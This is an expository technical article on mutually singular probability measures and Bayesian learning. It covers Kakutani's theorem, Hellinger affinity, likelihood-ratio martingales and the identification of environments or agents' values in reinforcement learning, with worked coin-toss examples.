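# Mutually singular environment measures and the Bayesian learning of agents' values

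## What singular measures are and where they enter Bayesian learning

A probability measure assigns a probability to every event. Two probability measures are mutually singular when some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. A Bayesian learner starts with a collection of candidate accounts of the process behind its data, gives each a prior probability, and after every observation moves weight toward the candidates under which that observation was more probable. If two candidates are mutually singular, a long enough run of data will tell them apart, which helps the learner. But if the true process and the learner's whole prior are mutually singular, the learner has given probability 0 to something that is certain to happen, and the standard theorem that its forecasts become accurate no longer applies.

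In 1948, Shizuo Kakutani worked out when two sequences of independent observations have mutually singular distributions. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on when people with different priors come to agree. Game theorists later used that theorem to ask whether players learn to predict one another. Researchers in general reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting in an unknown world, then adopted it from game theory. In both fields, a learner may be uncertain about another agent's values, meaning what that agent is trying to get.

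### Infinite histories

Singularity is interesting only when the data are infinite. Two measures on finite records are singular only if no record is possible under both, so one complete record shows which of them is wrong.

Suppose the learner receives observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, each from a finite set of symbols. A history is one infinite sequence of these observations. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), builds events from cylinder sets. The cylinder set of a finite record is the set of all infinite sequences that begin with that record. The first $t$ observations settle whether an event has occurred if it is a union of cylinder sets of length $t$, such as "the first three tosses are heads". Complements and countable unions of these sets give further events, some of which a finite record may not settle. One of Leike's examples is that all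 ravens are black, which a single white raven refutes but no finite number of black ones establishes. No finite record can either establish or refute that the frequency of heads tends to 0.6.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe learning as a sequence of ever finer partitions of the possible histories. With each observation, the learner finds out which cell of the next partition contains the actual history. If the partitions together generate every event of interest, the learner assigns probability 1 to the following convergence: their probability for any such event tends to 1 if the event is true and to 0 if it is false. Convergence may fail on a set of histories to which the learner gives probability 0, and the theorem does not rule out that the actual history is in that set.

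### Environments, policies and priors

Many learners also act. An environment is a rule giving the probability of each next observation, given the past observations and actions, and a policy is a rule giving the probability of each next action, given the past. Neither fixes the probability of a history alone, but together they do. If an agent follows policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, the record $a_1o_1\ldots a_to_t$ of actions and observations has probability

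$$\nu^\pi(a_1o_1\ldots a_to_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\,\nu(o_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k),$$

where $h_{k-1}$ is the record of the first $k-1$ rounds. The measure $\nu^\pi$ is the history measure of the pair. For someone who merely watches a coin there are no actions, and the environment is already a measure on histories. For an agent that acts, singularity is a relation between history measures, so it can depend on the policy: two environments that differ only in what follows a certain action produce the same history measure under a policy that never takes it.

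The learner does not know the environment. It has a prior $w$ that gives each candidate a weight, and the average of the candidates under those weights is the prior mixture,

$$\xi(A)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(A),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the candidates form a continuum. The mixture is the learner's overall forecast of the data. If half the weight lies on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 and half on one that does so with probability 0.6, the mixture gives heads on the first toss probability 0.55. After a record $h$ the posterior weight of a candidate is

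$$w(\nu\mid h)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)},$$

so a candidate gains weight exactly when the record was more probable under it than under the mixture. When the learner acts, the history measures $\nu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ take the places of $\nu$ and $\xi$. The factors for the policy then occur in both numerator and denominator and cancel, which means that the learner's own choices are not in themselves evidence about the environment.

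The word "value" has two senses here. An agent's values are its reward function or payoff function. The value of a policy is a number: the reward that the policy can be expected to earn in a given environment, with later rewards counting for less. With discount weights $\gamma_t$ that add up to $\Gamma$, Leike defines it at the start of the history as

$$V^\pi_\nu=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_t r_t\Big],$$

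which lies between 0 and 1 if every reward $r_t$ does. A chess player who wants only to win has the same values against every opponent, while the value of one particular way of playing is high against a novice and low against a grandmaster. In Leike's setting the reward arrives together with the observation, so the agent can read its own rewards off the record. Someone who watches from outside may see only what the agent does, and has to infer the reward function from that. Each candidate reward function, joined to an assumption about how the agent turns its wants into actions, gives a probability measure over the agent's behaviour. Questions about singular measures therefore arise for values in the same form as for coins.

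### Absolute continuity and singularity

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two probability measures on infinite histories. $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, written $P\ll Q$, if every event with $Q$-probability 0 also has $P$-probability 0. If $P$ is the truth and $Q$ is the learner's forecast, this means that the learner assigns probability 0 only to events whose true probability is 0. The measures are mutually singular, written $P\perp Q$, if some event $A$ has $P(A)=1$ and $Q(A)=0$. Singularity is symmetric, because the complement of $A$ has $Q$-probability 1 and $P$-probability 0. Absolute continuity is not symmetric, because even when $P\ll Q$, the forecast may give positive probability to events whose true probability is 0.

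Probability 0 matters because the learner cannot raise it by conditioning on more data. If $Q(A)=0$, then $Q(A\mid h)=Q(A\cap h)/Q(h)=0$ for every record $h$ to which the learner gave positive probability.

Local absolute continuity, the weaker, finite-time version, requires every finite record with $Q$-probability 0 to also have $P$-probability 0. Leike points out that without this condition, there is a positive probability that the learner will have to condition on something it considered impossible, and Bayes' rule then gives no answer. The condition ensures that updating never breaks down, but it places no restriction on events that can be decided only from a whole history.

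Two measures can be mutually singular even when every finite record is possible under both. Under a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5, a particular record of $n$ tosses has probability $0.5^n$. Under a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, it has probability $0.6^k\,0.4^{\,n-k}$, where $k$ is the number of heads. Both probabilities are positive for every record, so each measure is locally absolutely continuous with respect to the other. But by the law of large numbers, the frequency of heads tends to 0.6 with probability 1 under the second coin and probability 0 under the first, so the two measures are mutually singular.

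The evidence builds up gradually. A record of 100 tosses with 60 heads is about 7.5 times as probable under the second coin as under the first, so a learner who starts at even odds reaches a posterior of about 0.88 for the second coin. For 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the ratio exceeds 500 million. The total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two measures give to any one event, also grows with the number of tosses. It is 0.1 for a single toss, about 0.7 for a hundred, and below 1 for any finite number. For the infinite sequence it is exactly 1. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with worked simulations, notes that a distance of 1 is equivalent to mutual singularity.

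Between absolute continuity and singularity lies a range of mixed cases, which Lebesgue's decomposition theorem describes. Any measure $P$ splits in exactly one way into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$ and a part that is singular to it:

$$P=P_a+P_s,\qquad P_a\ll Q,\qquad P_s\perp Q.$$

For an event $A$, this is $P(A)=\int_A f\,dQ+P(A\cap N)$, where $f$ is a density and $N$ is an event with $Q(N)=0$. The share of probability in $P_s$ can be anything from 0, when $P\ll Q$, to 1, when $P\perp Q$. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) gives an example with both parts. Under $Q$, every coin toss is fair. Under $P$, the first toss is fair, and the later tosses are fair if the first lands heads but have bias 0.6 if it lands tails. Half of $P$ is then absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, and the other half is singular to it. Whether the data will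 ever separate the two measures depends on the first toss, so nobody can tell in advance whether such candidates are distinguishable.

Singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics for neural networks, uses "singular" in a different sense. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet explains to Filan that the word refers to a degenerate statistical model, in which some changes to the parameters leave the probability distribution unchanged.

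### Singularity inside the prior, and between the prior and the truth

Singularity can arise in two places in Bayesian learning. Two candidates in the prior can be mutually singular, which helps the posterior settle on the true candidate (identification). The truth can also be singular with respect to the prior mixture, which can make predictions fail. These two conditions are independent, and coin-toss examples can produce every combination of them.

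| Learner's prior | True process | Are the candidates mutually singular? | Is the truth singular to the prior mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on bias 0.5, half on bias 0.6 | Bias 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Half on bias 0.5, half on bias 0.6 | Bias 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform density over all biases | Bias 0.6 | Yes, every pair | Yes |
| Half on "always fair", half on "first toss has bias 0.6, the rest are fair" | Always fair | No | No |
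| The same | Bias 0.6 on every toss | No | Yes |

In the first row, the prior gives the truth positive probability, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. Absolute continuity follows because $\xi(A)\ge w(P)\,P(A)$, so an event that has probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under $P$. The truth can also be absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture when the prior gives it no weight. Leike describes a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 until its first tails and is fair from then on. A learner who is sure that the coin was always fair gives this process no weight, but the process is still absolutely continuous with respect to the learner's forecast, because tails eventually comes up and after that the process and the forecast assign the same probabilities.

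In the fourth row, the learner never identifies which candidate is true. One toss of heads moves the posterior for "always fair" from 0.5 to about 0.45, where it stays because the candidates agree about every later toss. The learner's forecasts are exactly right from the second toss on. Hutter builds on such cases when he gives up identification as a general goal and asks only for good predictions.

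The third row is the most instructive because its prior looks reasonable. It covers every possible bias, and the mixture gives any particular record of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads the positive probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$. But the event "the frequency of heads tends to 0.6" has probability 0 under the mixture, since a uniform density puts no weight on any single point. QuantEcon explains that when the candidates are coins of different bias, the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture only if the prior puts positive probability on the true bias. The candidates' mutual singularity, which is useful for identification, also makes the truth singular to the mixture under this prior.

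How much harm this does depends on what the learner wants to forecast. With the uniform prior, its probability of heads on the next toss is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which tends to the true bias of 0.6, but its forecast of the entire future stays at total variation distance 1 from the truth. In the second row, even the forecast for the next toss is wrong, because the true bias is 0.7 and the posterior settles on 0.6, the nearer of the two candidates. The truth can therefore be singular to the prior mixture whether or not the learner's next-toss forecasts converge to the true probability.

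When there are finitely many outcomes, a careful learner can rule out the second kind of singularity from the start by giving each outcome positive probability. No measure can do this over infinite histories, because there are uncountably many of them and at most countably many can have positive probability. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that rationality does not require absolute continuity. They ask which measure a rational prior should be absolutely continuous with respect to, and observe that in large spaces no single measure would serve for all. They also doubt that the condition captures closeness of opinion, though the literature often describes it that way. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025), for example, calls it the classical sense in which priors are "initially sufficiently close". Two priors violate absolute continuity if one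 gives an event probability 0 and the other gives it one in a million, but not if they give it 0.01 and 0.99. The condition is still hard to give up, because *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that it is essentially necessary for two forecasts of the whole future to converge.

*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, a 1997 discussion paper from Columbia University's economics department, proves that two priors drawn at random from the space of all priors are almost surely mutually singular, under a definition of a random draw that its abstract calls very unrestrictive. The result shows that absolute continuity is a substantial assumption about beliefs. It is less useful for predicting how two actual learners will fare, because people do not choose priors at random. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who at first expects 11 per cent heads and an optimist who expects 89 per cent.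 Their mixtures are mutually absolutely continuous because both spread a density over every bias of a coin with independent tosses. Nielsen and Stewart would reply that the two learners share a model, and that assuming absolute continuity means assuming this much agreement from the start. For many such models, numerical tests on the probabilities of single observations can determine whether two measures are mutually singular.

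## Testing whether two environments are mutually singular

The test compares two measures one observation at a time and adds up the differences. Let $P$ be the measure that generates the data and $Q$ an alternative. For an agent that acts, these are the history measures $\nu^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$ of two environments under the same policy. We assume, except in some examples, that every finite record has positive probability under both measures, so no single observation can rule either out.

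### The likelihood ratio

After $n$ observations, the likelihood ratio of $Q$ to $P$ is

$$Z_n=\frac{Q(x_1\ldots x_n)}{P(x_1\ldots x_n)}.$$

A learner who starts at even odds between the two has posterior odds of exactly $Z_n$ in favour of $Q$. The ratio starts at 1, and each new observation $x$ after a record $h$ multiplies it by $Q(x\mid h)/P(x\mid h)$. If $P$ is true, the expected value of this factor is

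$$\sum_x P(x\mid h)\,\frac{Q(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid h)}=\sum_x Q(x\mid h)=1.$$

So whatever has happened up to now, the expected next value of the ratio is its present value. A process with this property is called a martingale. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below 0 converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so under $P$ the ratio $Z_n$ has such a limit, $Z_\infty$.

This limit determines how the two measures are related, through a formula that Mayer (2024), in *A characterization of mutual absolute continuity of probability measures*, restates:

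$$Q(A)=\int_A Z_\infty\,dP+Q(A\cap\{Z_\infty=\infty\}).$$

This is Lebesgue's decomposition again, with the limit of the likelihood ratio as the density and the second term as the singular part of $Q$. If $P$ and $Q$ are mutually singular, some event $A$ has $P(A)=1$ and $Q(A)=0$. The formula then gives $0=\int_A Z_\infty\,dP$, which is the mean of $Z_\infty$ under $P$ because $P(A)=1$. A nonnegative variable with mean 0 is 0 with probability 1, so $Z_n$ tends to 0 with probability 1 under the true measure $P$. Conversely, if $Z_\infty=0$ with $P$-probability 1, the first term vanishes and $Q$ is concentrated on an event of $P$-probability 0.

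$Z_n$ can tend to 0 even though its mean stays at 1. If $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ is a coin with bias 0.6, heads multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. These factors average to 1, but their product is 0.96, so on a record with equally many heads and tails the ratio is about 0.13 after 100 tosses and about $1.4\times10^{-9}$ after 1,000. The mean stays at 1 because a few very rare records have very large ratios. For instance, a hundred heads in a row would give a ratio above 80 million.

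### Hellinger affinity and Kakutani's theorem

Since the mean of $Z_n$ is always 1, it cannot serve as a test. The mean of $\sqrt{Z_n}$ can, because taking the root shrinks the rare enormous values. For a single observation with distribution $p$ under one measure and $q$ under the other, this mean is the Hellinger affinity

$$\rho(p,q)=\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}.$$

The affinity of two distributions is 1 if they are equal, 0 if they are mutually singular, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. For coins with biases $a$ and $b$, it is $\sqrt{ab}+\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}$. When the observations are independent under both measures, their affinities multiply, so the affinity of whole records of length $n$ is $\mathbb{E}_P\sqrt{Z_n}=\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_n$, where $\rho_k$ is the affinity for the $k$th observation.

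Kakutani's theorem of 1948 concerns independent observations whose distributions under $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent, meaning absolutely continuous with respect to each other, for every $k$. There are then only two possibilities for the infinite sequences:

$$P\perp Q\iff\prod_k\rho_k=0\iff\sum_k(1-\rho_k)=\infty,$$

and otherwise $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent. The product and the sum give the same verdict because $-\ln\rho_k$ is close to $1-\rho_k$ when $\rho_k$ is close to 1.

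QuantEcon outlines the usual proof. If the product is 0, the mean of $\sqrt{Z_n}$ tends to 0. The mean of the limit cannot exceed the limit of the means (Fatou's lemma), so $Z_\infty=0$ under $P$ and the measures are mutually singular. If the product is positive, one expands a square and uses independence to obtain, for $m<n$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big(\sqrt{Z_n}-\sqrt{Z_m}\big)^2=2\Big(1-\prod_{k=m+1}^{n}\rho_k\Big).$$

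The later factors of a positive infinite product multiply to nearly 1, so the right side is small for large $m$, and $\sqrt{Z_n}$ converges in mean square. The limit $Z_\infty$ therefore has mean 1, so the singular part of $Q$ has probability zero. Affinity is symmetric, so the same argument works with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged.

The result is all-or-nothing because the observations are independent. Whether $Z_n$ tends to 0 does not depend on any finite number of them, so by Kolmogorov's 0–1 law this event has probability 0 or 1. Ritter (1979), in *On Kakutani’s Dichotomy Theorem for Infinite Products of not Necessarily Independent Functions*, starts from this law to study dichotomies without independence. He also states a one-sided form of Kakutani's theorem: if each $Q_k$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P_k$, then $Q$ is either absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ or singular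 to it.

The one-sided form allows one measure to be absolutely continuous with respect to the other without the reverse being true. Suppose that under $Q$ every toss is fair, while under $P$ toss $k$ lands on its edge with probability $1/2^{k+1}$ and is otherwise fair. The product of the affinities is about 0.76, so the measures are not singular, and $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. But the probability that the coin ever lands on its edge is about 0.42 under $P$ and zero under $Q$, so $P$ is not absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$.

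### Constant and fading biases

Affinities also give bounds on how well anyone can do with finite data. At even prior odds the best test picks the measure under which the record $h$ was more probable. It errs with probability $\tfrac12\sum_h\min(P(h),Q(h))$. If $A_n$ is the product of the first $n$ affinities, this error lies between two limits:

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\sqrt{1-A_n^2}\Big)\;\le\;\text{error}\;\le\;\tfrac12A_n.$$

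The upper bound holds because the smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product. Together, the bounds imply that the best test's error tends to 0 exactly when $A_n$ does, which happens exactly when the environments are mutually singular.

For biases 0.5 and 0.6, the affinity is $\sqrt{0.30}+\sqrt{0.20}\approx0.99494$ per toss. A single toss provides very little evidence, but the affinity falls to $0.99494^{100}\approx0.60$ after 100 tosses and $0.99494^{1000}\approx0.006$ after 1,000. The error is at most half the affinity, or about 0.30 and 0.003 respectively. The binomial distribution gives smaller actual errors of about 0.16 and 0.0007.

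The theorem is more informative when the difference between the coins fades. The table compares a fair coin with four rivals.

| Bias of the rival on toss $k$ | $1-\rho_k$ | $A_n$ after 1,000 tosses | $A_n$ after 1,000,000 tosses | Relation to the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0051 | 0.006 | below $10^{-2200}$ | Singular |
| $0.5+1/(4\sqrt k)$ | about $1/(32k)$ | 0.79 | 0.63 | Singular |
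| $0.5+1/(4k)$ | about $1/(32k^2)$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | Equivalent |
| 0.6 up to toss 1,000, then 0.5 | 0.0051, then 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 | Equivalent |

The second and third rivals both start with a bias of 0.75 and approach fairness. For a bias of $0.5+\delta$ with small $\delta$, the loss of affinity is about $\delta^2/2$, so whether a rival can be identified with certainty depends on whether its squared deviations have a finite sum. For the second rival they shrink like $1/k$, which has an infinite sum, so someone who saw the entire infinite sequence could identify it with certainty. For the third they shrink like $1/k^2$, which has a finite sum, and even with the whole sequence the best test would have an error of between 0.34 and 0.47, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

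The frequency of heads tends to 0.5 for both the second rival and the fair coin, so the law of large numbers cannot separate them as it separated biases of 0.5 and 0.6. The expected surplus of heads grows like $\sqrt n/2$, which is one standard deviation of the count at every $n$, so a test based only on the total number of heads errs about 31 per cent of the time however long the record is. The likelihood ratio does better because it gives more weight to the early tosses, where the bias is larger.

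It improves extremely slowly, though. After a million tosses the best test still errs with probability at least 0.11, and $A_n$ falls below 0.1 only after about $5\times10^{31}$ tosses. The size of the deviation greatly affects this delay but doesn't affect whether the measures are mutually singular. QuantEcon makes the same comparison with normally distributed observations whose mean shifts by $2/\sqrt k$ or $2/k$. Relative to the noise, these shifts are four times as large as the coin's, and in the singular case the affinity of the records falls to about 0.04 after only 400 observations.

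### Observations that depend on the past

Most environments have memory, so the distribution of the next observation depends on the record so far. Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev (1977), in *On the question of absolute continuity and singularity of probability measures*, generalised Kakutani's criterion to arbitrary random sequences. The affinity at step $k$ becomes a conditional one, which compares the two forecasts after the actual record $h_{k-1}$:

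$$\rho_k(h_{k-1})=\sum_x\sqrt{P(x\mid h_{k-1})\,Q(x\mid h_{k-1})}.$$

Since it depends on the record, the sum of $1-\rho_k(h_{k-1})$ may be finite on some histories and infinite on others. Provided that $P$ is locally absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, the criterion has two halves:

- $P\ll Q$ exactly when the sum is finite with $P$-probability 1.
- $P\perp Q$ exactly when the sum is infinite with $P$-probability 1.

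Pukelsheim (1986) proves both halves in *Predictable criteria for absolute continuity and singularity of two probability measures* and shows that replacing the square root with the $p$th root gives the same result for any $p>1$. The local condition is necessary. For the coin that can land on its edge, the affinities have a finite sum, but $P$ is not absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$.

In *Countable state shifts and uniqueness of g-measures*, Johansson, Öberg and Pollicott sketch why the first half holds. They take the log-likelihood ratio of the true measure to its rival and cap its largest jumps. Under the true measure, this process drifts upwards, and it converges exactly when its total drift and variance are both finite. At each step, the drift and variance together are comparable in size to the squared Hellinger distance $\sum_x(\sqrt{P(x\mid h)}-\sqrt{Q(x\mid h)})^2$, which equals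 $2(1-\rho_k)$. The evidence therefore levels off if these squared distances have a finite sum along the history, and otherwise keeps growing.

The criterion is easy to apply to Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose that two finite chains allow the same transitions and differ only in the probabilities of the transitions out of one state. Every visit to that state adds the same positive amount to the sum, so the two measures are mutually singular if the true chain is certain to visit it infinitely often, and equivalent if the chain is certain to visit it only finitely many times. In *Absolute continuity and singularity of locally absolutely continuous probability distributions. II*, Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev (1980) derive criteria for Markov chains, Gaussian processes and several other classes.

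For an agent that acts, each round consists of an action and an observation, and the conditional affinity of the two history measures is

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\sum_o\sqrt{\nu(o\mid ha)\,\mu(o\mid ha)}.$$

The policy affects the sum only by weighting the actions. An action that would reveal the difference between two environments contributes in proportion to the probability that the agent takes it, so an agent whose exploration fades fast enough can keep the two history measures from being mutually singular.

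Memory can also make two environments mutually singular when they follow the same law and differ only in their initial pasts. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, each symbol is $+1$ or $-1$, and the next one is $+1$ with probability $e^s/(e^s+e^{-s})$. Here $s=\sum_i a_ix_i$, where $x_i$ is the symbol $i$ steps back and the positive weights $a_i$ have a finite sum. One process starts from an infinite past of $+1$s and the other from one of $-1$s. After $n$ steps the initial past still has influence $r_n=\sum_{i\ge n}a_i$, and the loss of affinity at that step is at least a constant times $r_n^2$. If the squares $r_n^2$ have an infinite sum, the measures are mutually singular.

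Weights proportional to $i^{-3/2}$ have this effect, since $r_n$ then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. With weights proportional to $i^{-2}$, $r_n$ shrinks like $1/n$ and the two processes are equivalent. The boundary is the same as for the fading coins. If the weights also add up to less than 1, the process can settle into only one stationary distribution. The two processes then have the same long-run frequencies of every finite pattern, but they are still singular if the weights are proportional to $i^{-3/2}$. Johansson and colleagues interpret absolute continuity here to mean that no test could distinguish the two starting conditions with probability 1.

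### Measures that are neither singular nor equivalent

When observations depend on the past, the sum can be finite on some histories and infinite on others, each with positive probability. Pukelsheim's proof covers this case too. The absolutely continuous part of $P$ is its restriction to the histories with a finite sum, and the singular part is its restriction to those with an infinite sum.

In Hutter's example of a coin whose later bias depends on the first toss, one observation shows which part the history belongs to, but in other cases an observer may never find out. Let $Q$ be a coin with bias 0.6, and let $P$ be a coin that has bias 0.6 until tails first outnumber heads and is fair from then on. The probability that tails ever take the lead is $0.4/0.6=2/3$. If they do, every later toss adds 0.0051 to the sum, which becomes infinite. If they never do, the sum is 0. Two thirds of $P$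 is therefore singular to $Q$, and the other third coincides with $Q$. An observer knows which case has occurred once tails take the lead, but can never be sure while heads stay level or ahead. With heads ahead by 10, the probability that tails will still take the lead is about 1 per cent.

Gabriyelyan (2008), in *Absolute continuity and singularity of two probability measures on a filtered space*, gives a formula for the size of the absolutely continuous part. In place of the square root one takes unequal powers of the two probabilities, lets the records grow, and then moves the exponent $\alpha$ up towards 1:

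$$\text{absolutely continuous share of }P=\lim_{\alpha\to1}\,\lim_{n\to\infty}\sum_{h}P(h)^{\alpha}\,Q(h)^{1-\alpha},$$

where the sum runs over the records $h$ of length $n$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the sum is the ordinary affinity, which shows whether there is any overlap but not how much of $P$ lies in it. For the coin that can land on its edge, the affinity tends to 0.76, and the formula gives 0.58, which is the probability that the coin never does so.

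Some dependent processes still obey a dichotomy. Any two Gaussian measures are either equivalent or mutually singular, which Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev derived from their criterion. Ritter's theorem also covers ergodic measures, which give probability 0 or 1 to every event that a given group of transformations leaves unchanged. If those transformations preserve the null events of a second measure, the ergodic measure is either absolutely continuous with respect to the second measure or singular to it.

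### What finite data can show

One determines whether $P$ and $Q$ are mutually singular by calculation from the two fully specified measures. No finite record bears on the answer. QuantEcon observes that dropping finitely many factors never changes whether Kakutani's product is positive. Mayer expresses the same idea for dependent data with $M_n$, the conditional affinity of everything after step $n$ given the record up to that step. The measures are equivalent exactly when $M_n$ tends to 1 with probability 1 under both of them. For independent observations, $M_n$ is the product of the affinities after step $n$, which is 0 at every $n$ in the singular case. Mayer describes his criterion as mainly theoretical because computing $M_n$ requires the whole future of both processes.

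An observer who has only samples from two unknown processes therefore cannot tell whether the processes are mutually singular. The processes might be identical from the next observation on, no matter how different the samples look. A small difference might also persist forever between processes whose samples look alike.

Singularity is also a poor guide to how easily a learner can distinguish two candidates in practice. The rival in the last row of the table, with bias 0.6 for 1,000 tosses and 0.5 afterwards, is equivalent to the fair coin, but the best test confuses the two only about 7 times in 10,000. The best test does worse against the rival with bias $0.5+1/(4\sqrt k)$, which is singular to the fair coin: even after a million tosses, it errs at least 11 per cent of the time. For a learner with limited data, the product of the affinities so far is more useful.

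A finite record can still provide strong evidence against one of the candidates. Because $Z_n$ is a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below 0, the probability under $P$ that it ever reaches a level $c$ is at most $1/c$ (Ville's inequality). An observer who rejects $P$ as soon as the ratio reaches 100 therefore rejects a true $P$ at most 1 per cent of the time, even if they check after every observation, with no limit on the number of observations. This guarantee does not require singularity, but if $P$ and $Q$ are mutually singular and $Q$ is true, the ratio is also certain to reach 100 eventually, and every higher level too.

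## Identifying the true environment among singular candidates

A learner usually has more than two candidates, so the true one has to outweigh all the others together. Let $P$ be the true measure, with prior weight $w>0$, and let $Q_1,Q_2,\ldots$ be the other candidates, with positive weights $w_1,w_2,\ldots$ that add up to $1-w$. The learner identifies $P$ if the posterior probability of $P$ tends to 1 with $P$-probability 1.

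### Countably many candidates

If the candidates are finite in number or can be listed in a sequence, the learner identifies $P$ exactly when $P$ is singular to every $Q_i$. The proof combines the rivals into a single measure, $R=\frac{1}{1-w}\sum_i w_iQ_i$. After a record $h$, the posterior odds against the truth are

$$\frac{1-w(P\mid h)}{w(P\mid h)}=\frac{1-w}{w}\cdot\frac{R(h)}{P(h)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of $R$ to $P$, which tends to 0 with $P$-probability 1 exactly when $P$ and $R$ are mutually singular. We still need to show that $P$ is singular to $R$ exactly when it is singular to every $Q_i$.

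Suppose that $P\perp Q_i$ for every $i$. Then for each $i$ there is an event $A_i$ with $P(A_i)=1$ and $Q_i(A_i)=0$. Let $A$ be the event that all the $A_i$ occur. Each $A_i$ fails with $P$-probability 0, and a countable union of events of probability 0 has probability 0, so $P(A)=1$. Since $A$ lies inside every $A_i$, we have $Q_i(A)=0$ for every $i$, so $R(A)=0$. Conversely, if $P(A)=1$ and $R(A)=0$ for some event $A$, then $Q_i(A)=0$ for every $i$, because every weight is positive.

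When some rival is not singular to the truth, the same formula gives the probability of failure, which is the share of $P$ that is absolutely continuous with respect to $R$. If the true coin has bias 0.6 until tails take the lead and is fair from then on, and its only rival has a constant bias of 0.6, this share is one third. The posterior probability of the true coin then stays at its prior value with probability one third, and otherwise tends to 1.

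The prior weights affect how long identification takes but not whether it happens. Suppose that a learner gives bias 0.6 a prior probability of 0.01 and bias 0.5 the other 0.99, and that 0.6 is true. The odds start at 99 to 1 against the truth. With the factors of 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails from the previous section, each toss adds on average

$$0.6\ln1.2+0.4\ln0.8\approx0.0201$$

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.6. At this average drift the odds reach even after $\ln 99/0.0201\approx228$ tosses, and the posterior reaches 0.99 after another 228. Individual runs vary a great deal. The logarithm of the odds has a standard deviation of about 3 after 228 tosses, so a posterior of 0.05 or 0.95 at that point would not be unusual. After 1,000 tosses, the probability that the fair coin is still ahead is below 1 per cent.

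Halving a small prior weight delays the crossing to even odds by only about 34 tosses, and a learner who gave the true bias one chance in a million would need about 686. The difference between the candidates matters far more. If the true coin has the fading bias $0.5+1/(4\sqrt k)$ on toss $k$ and the rival is fair, the two are still mutually singular, so the learner is certain to identify the true coin eventually. But if the odds against the true coin start at the same 99 to 1, they take about $5\times10^{15}$ tosses to become even at the average drift.

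### Candidates that overlap

Suppose one candidate, $F$, is a fair coin, and the other, $M$, is a process that is a fair coin with probability one half and otherwise always lands heads. The learner gives each a prior probability of one half, and $F$ is true. The two are not mutually singular, because $M$ is a mixture that gives weight one half to $F$.

While only heads appear, the learner moves toward $M$. The posterior of $F$ falls to 0.4 after one head and to about 0.06 after five. The first tail rules out "heads for ever". Any record that contains a tail is exactly half as probable under $M$ as under $F$, so the posterior of the fair coin becomes

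$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac23$$

and stays there however many tosses follow.

This failure does not harm the learner's forecasts, because once a tail has appeared both candidates give heads a probability of one half on every later toss. The failure also depends on how the learner divides up the possibilities. The prior mixture here is three quarters fair coin and one quarter "heads for ever", so a second learner could list those two processes as the candidates, with weights 0.75 and 0.25. These candidates would be mutually singular, and the first tail would rule out "heads for ever". Both learners would make the same forecasts after every record, so a learner who cares only about forecasts has no reason to prefer one list to the other.

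### Uncountably many candidates

The proof for countable classes takes the intersection of the events $A_i$, a step that can fail with uncountably many candidates. For example, a learner may wonder whether a sequence of tosses is random or follows a fixed rule. The learner puts half the prior on a fair coin and spreads the other half uniformly over all deterministic sequences, each a candidate that gives its own history probability 1.

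Any two of these candidates are mutually singular. For a deterministic sequence $x$, the event "the history is exactly $x$" has probability 1 under that candidate and 0 under every other candidate, including the fair coin. But drawing a sequence uniformly at random is the same as tossing a fair coin forever, so the deterministic half of the prior gives every record of $n$ tosses probability $2^{-n}$, as the fair coin does. The likelihood ratio between the two halves is therefore always 1, and the posterior probability of the fair coin stays at one half.

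For each $x$, the event "the history is not $x$" separates the fair coin from $x$. The intersection of these events over all $x$ is empty, so no single event separates the fair coin from all the sequences. The criterion with $R$ still applies to any single candidate of positive weight, but here $R$ is the fair coin itself.

The consequences are worse if the true environment is a deterministic sequence. If the coin lands heads every time, then after a million heads the learner still gives the fair coin a probability of one half. The other half of the posterior lies on sequences that begin with a million heads and continue in every possible way, so the learner still forecasts heads on the next toss with probability one half. A positive prior weight on "heads for ever" would prevent this. Even a weight of one in a million would make this candidate more probable than the fair coin after about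 20 heads.

### One estimator for every candidate

What the class lacks is an estimator that works for all its members. Breiman, Le Cam and Schwartz investigated when such estimators exist in *Consistent Estimates and Zero-One Sets* (1964). The condition asks for one measurable function $\varphi$ from infinite histories to candidates such that

$$P(\varphi=P)=1\quad\text{for every candidate }P.$$

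In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) use this condition in an economic theory of choice and describe $\varphi$ as essentially a consistent estimator.

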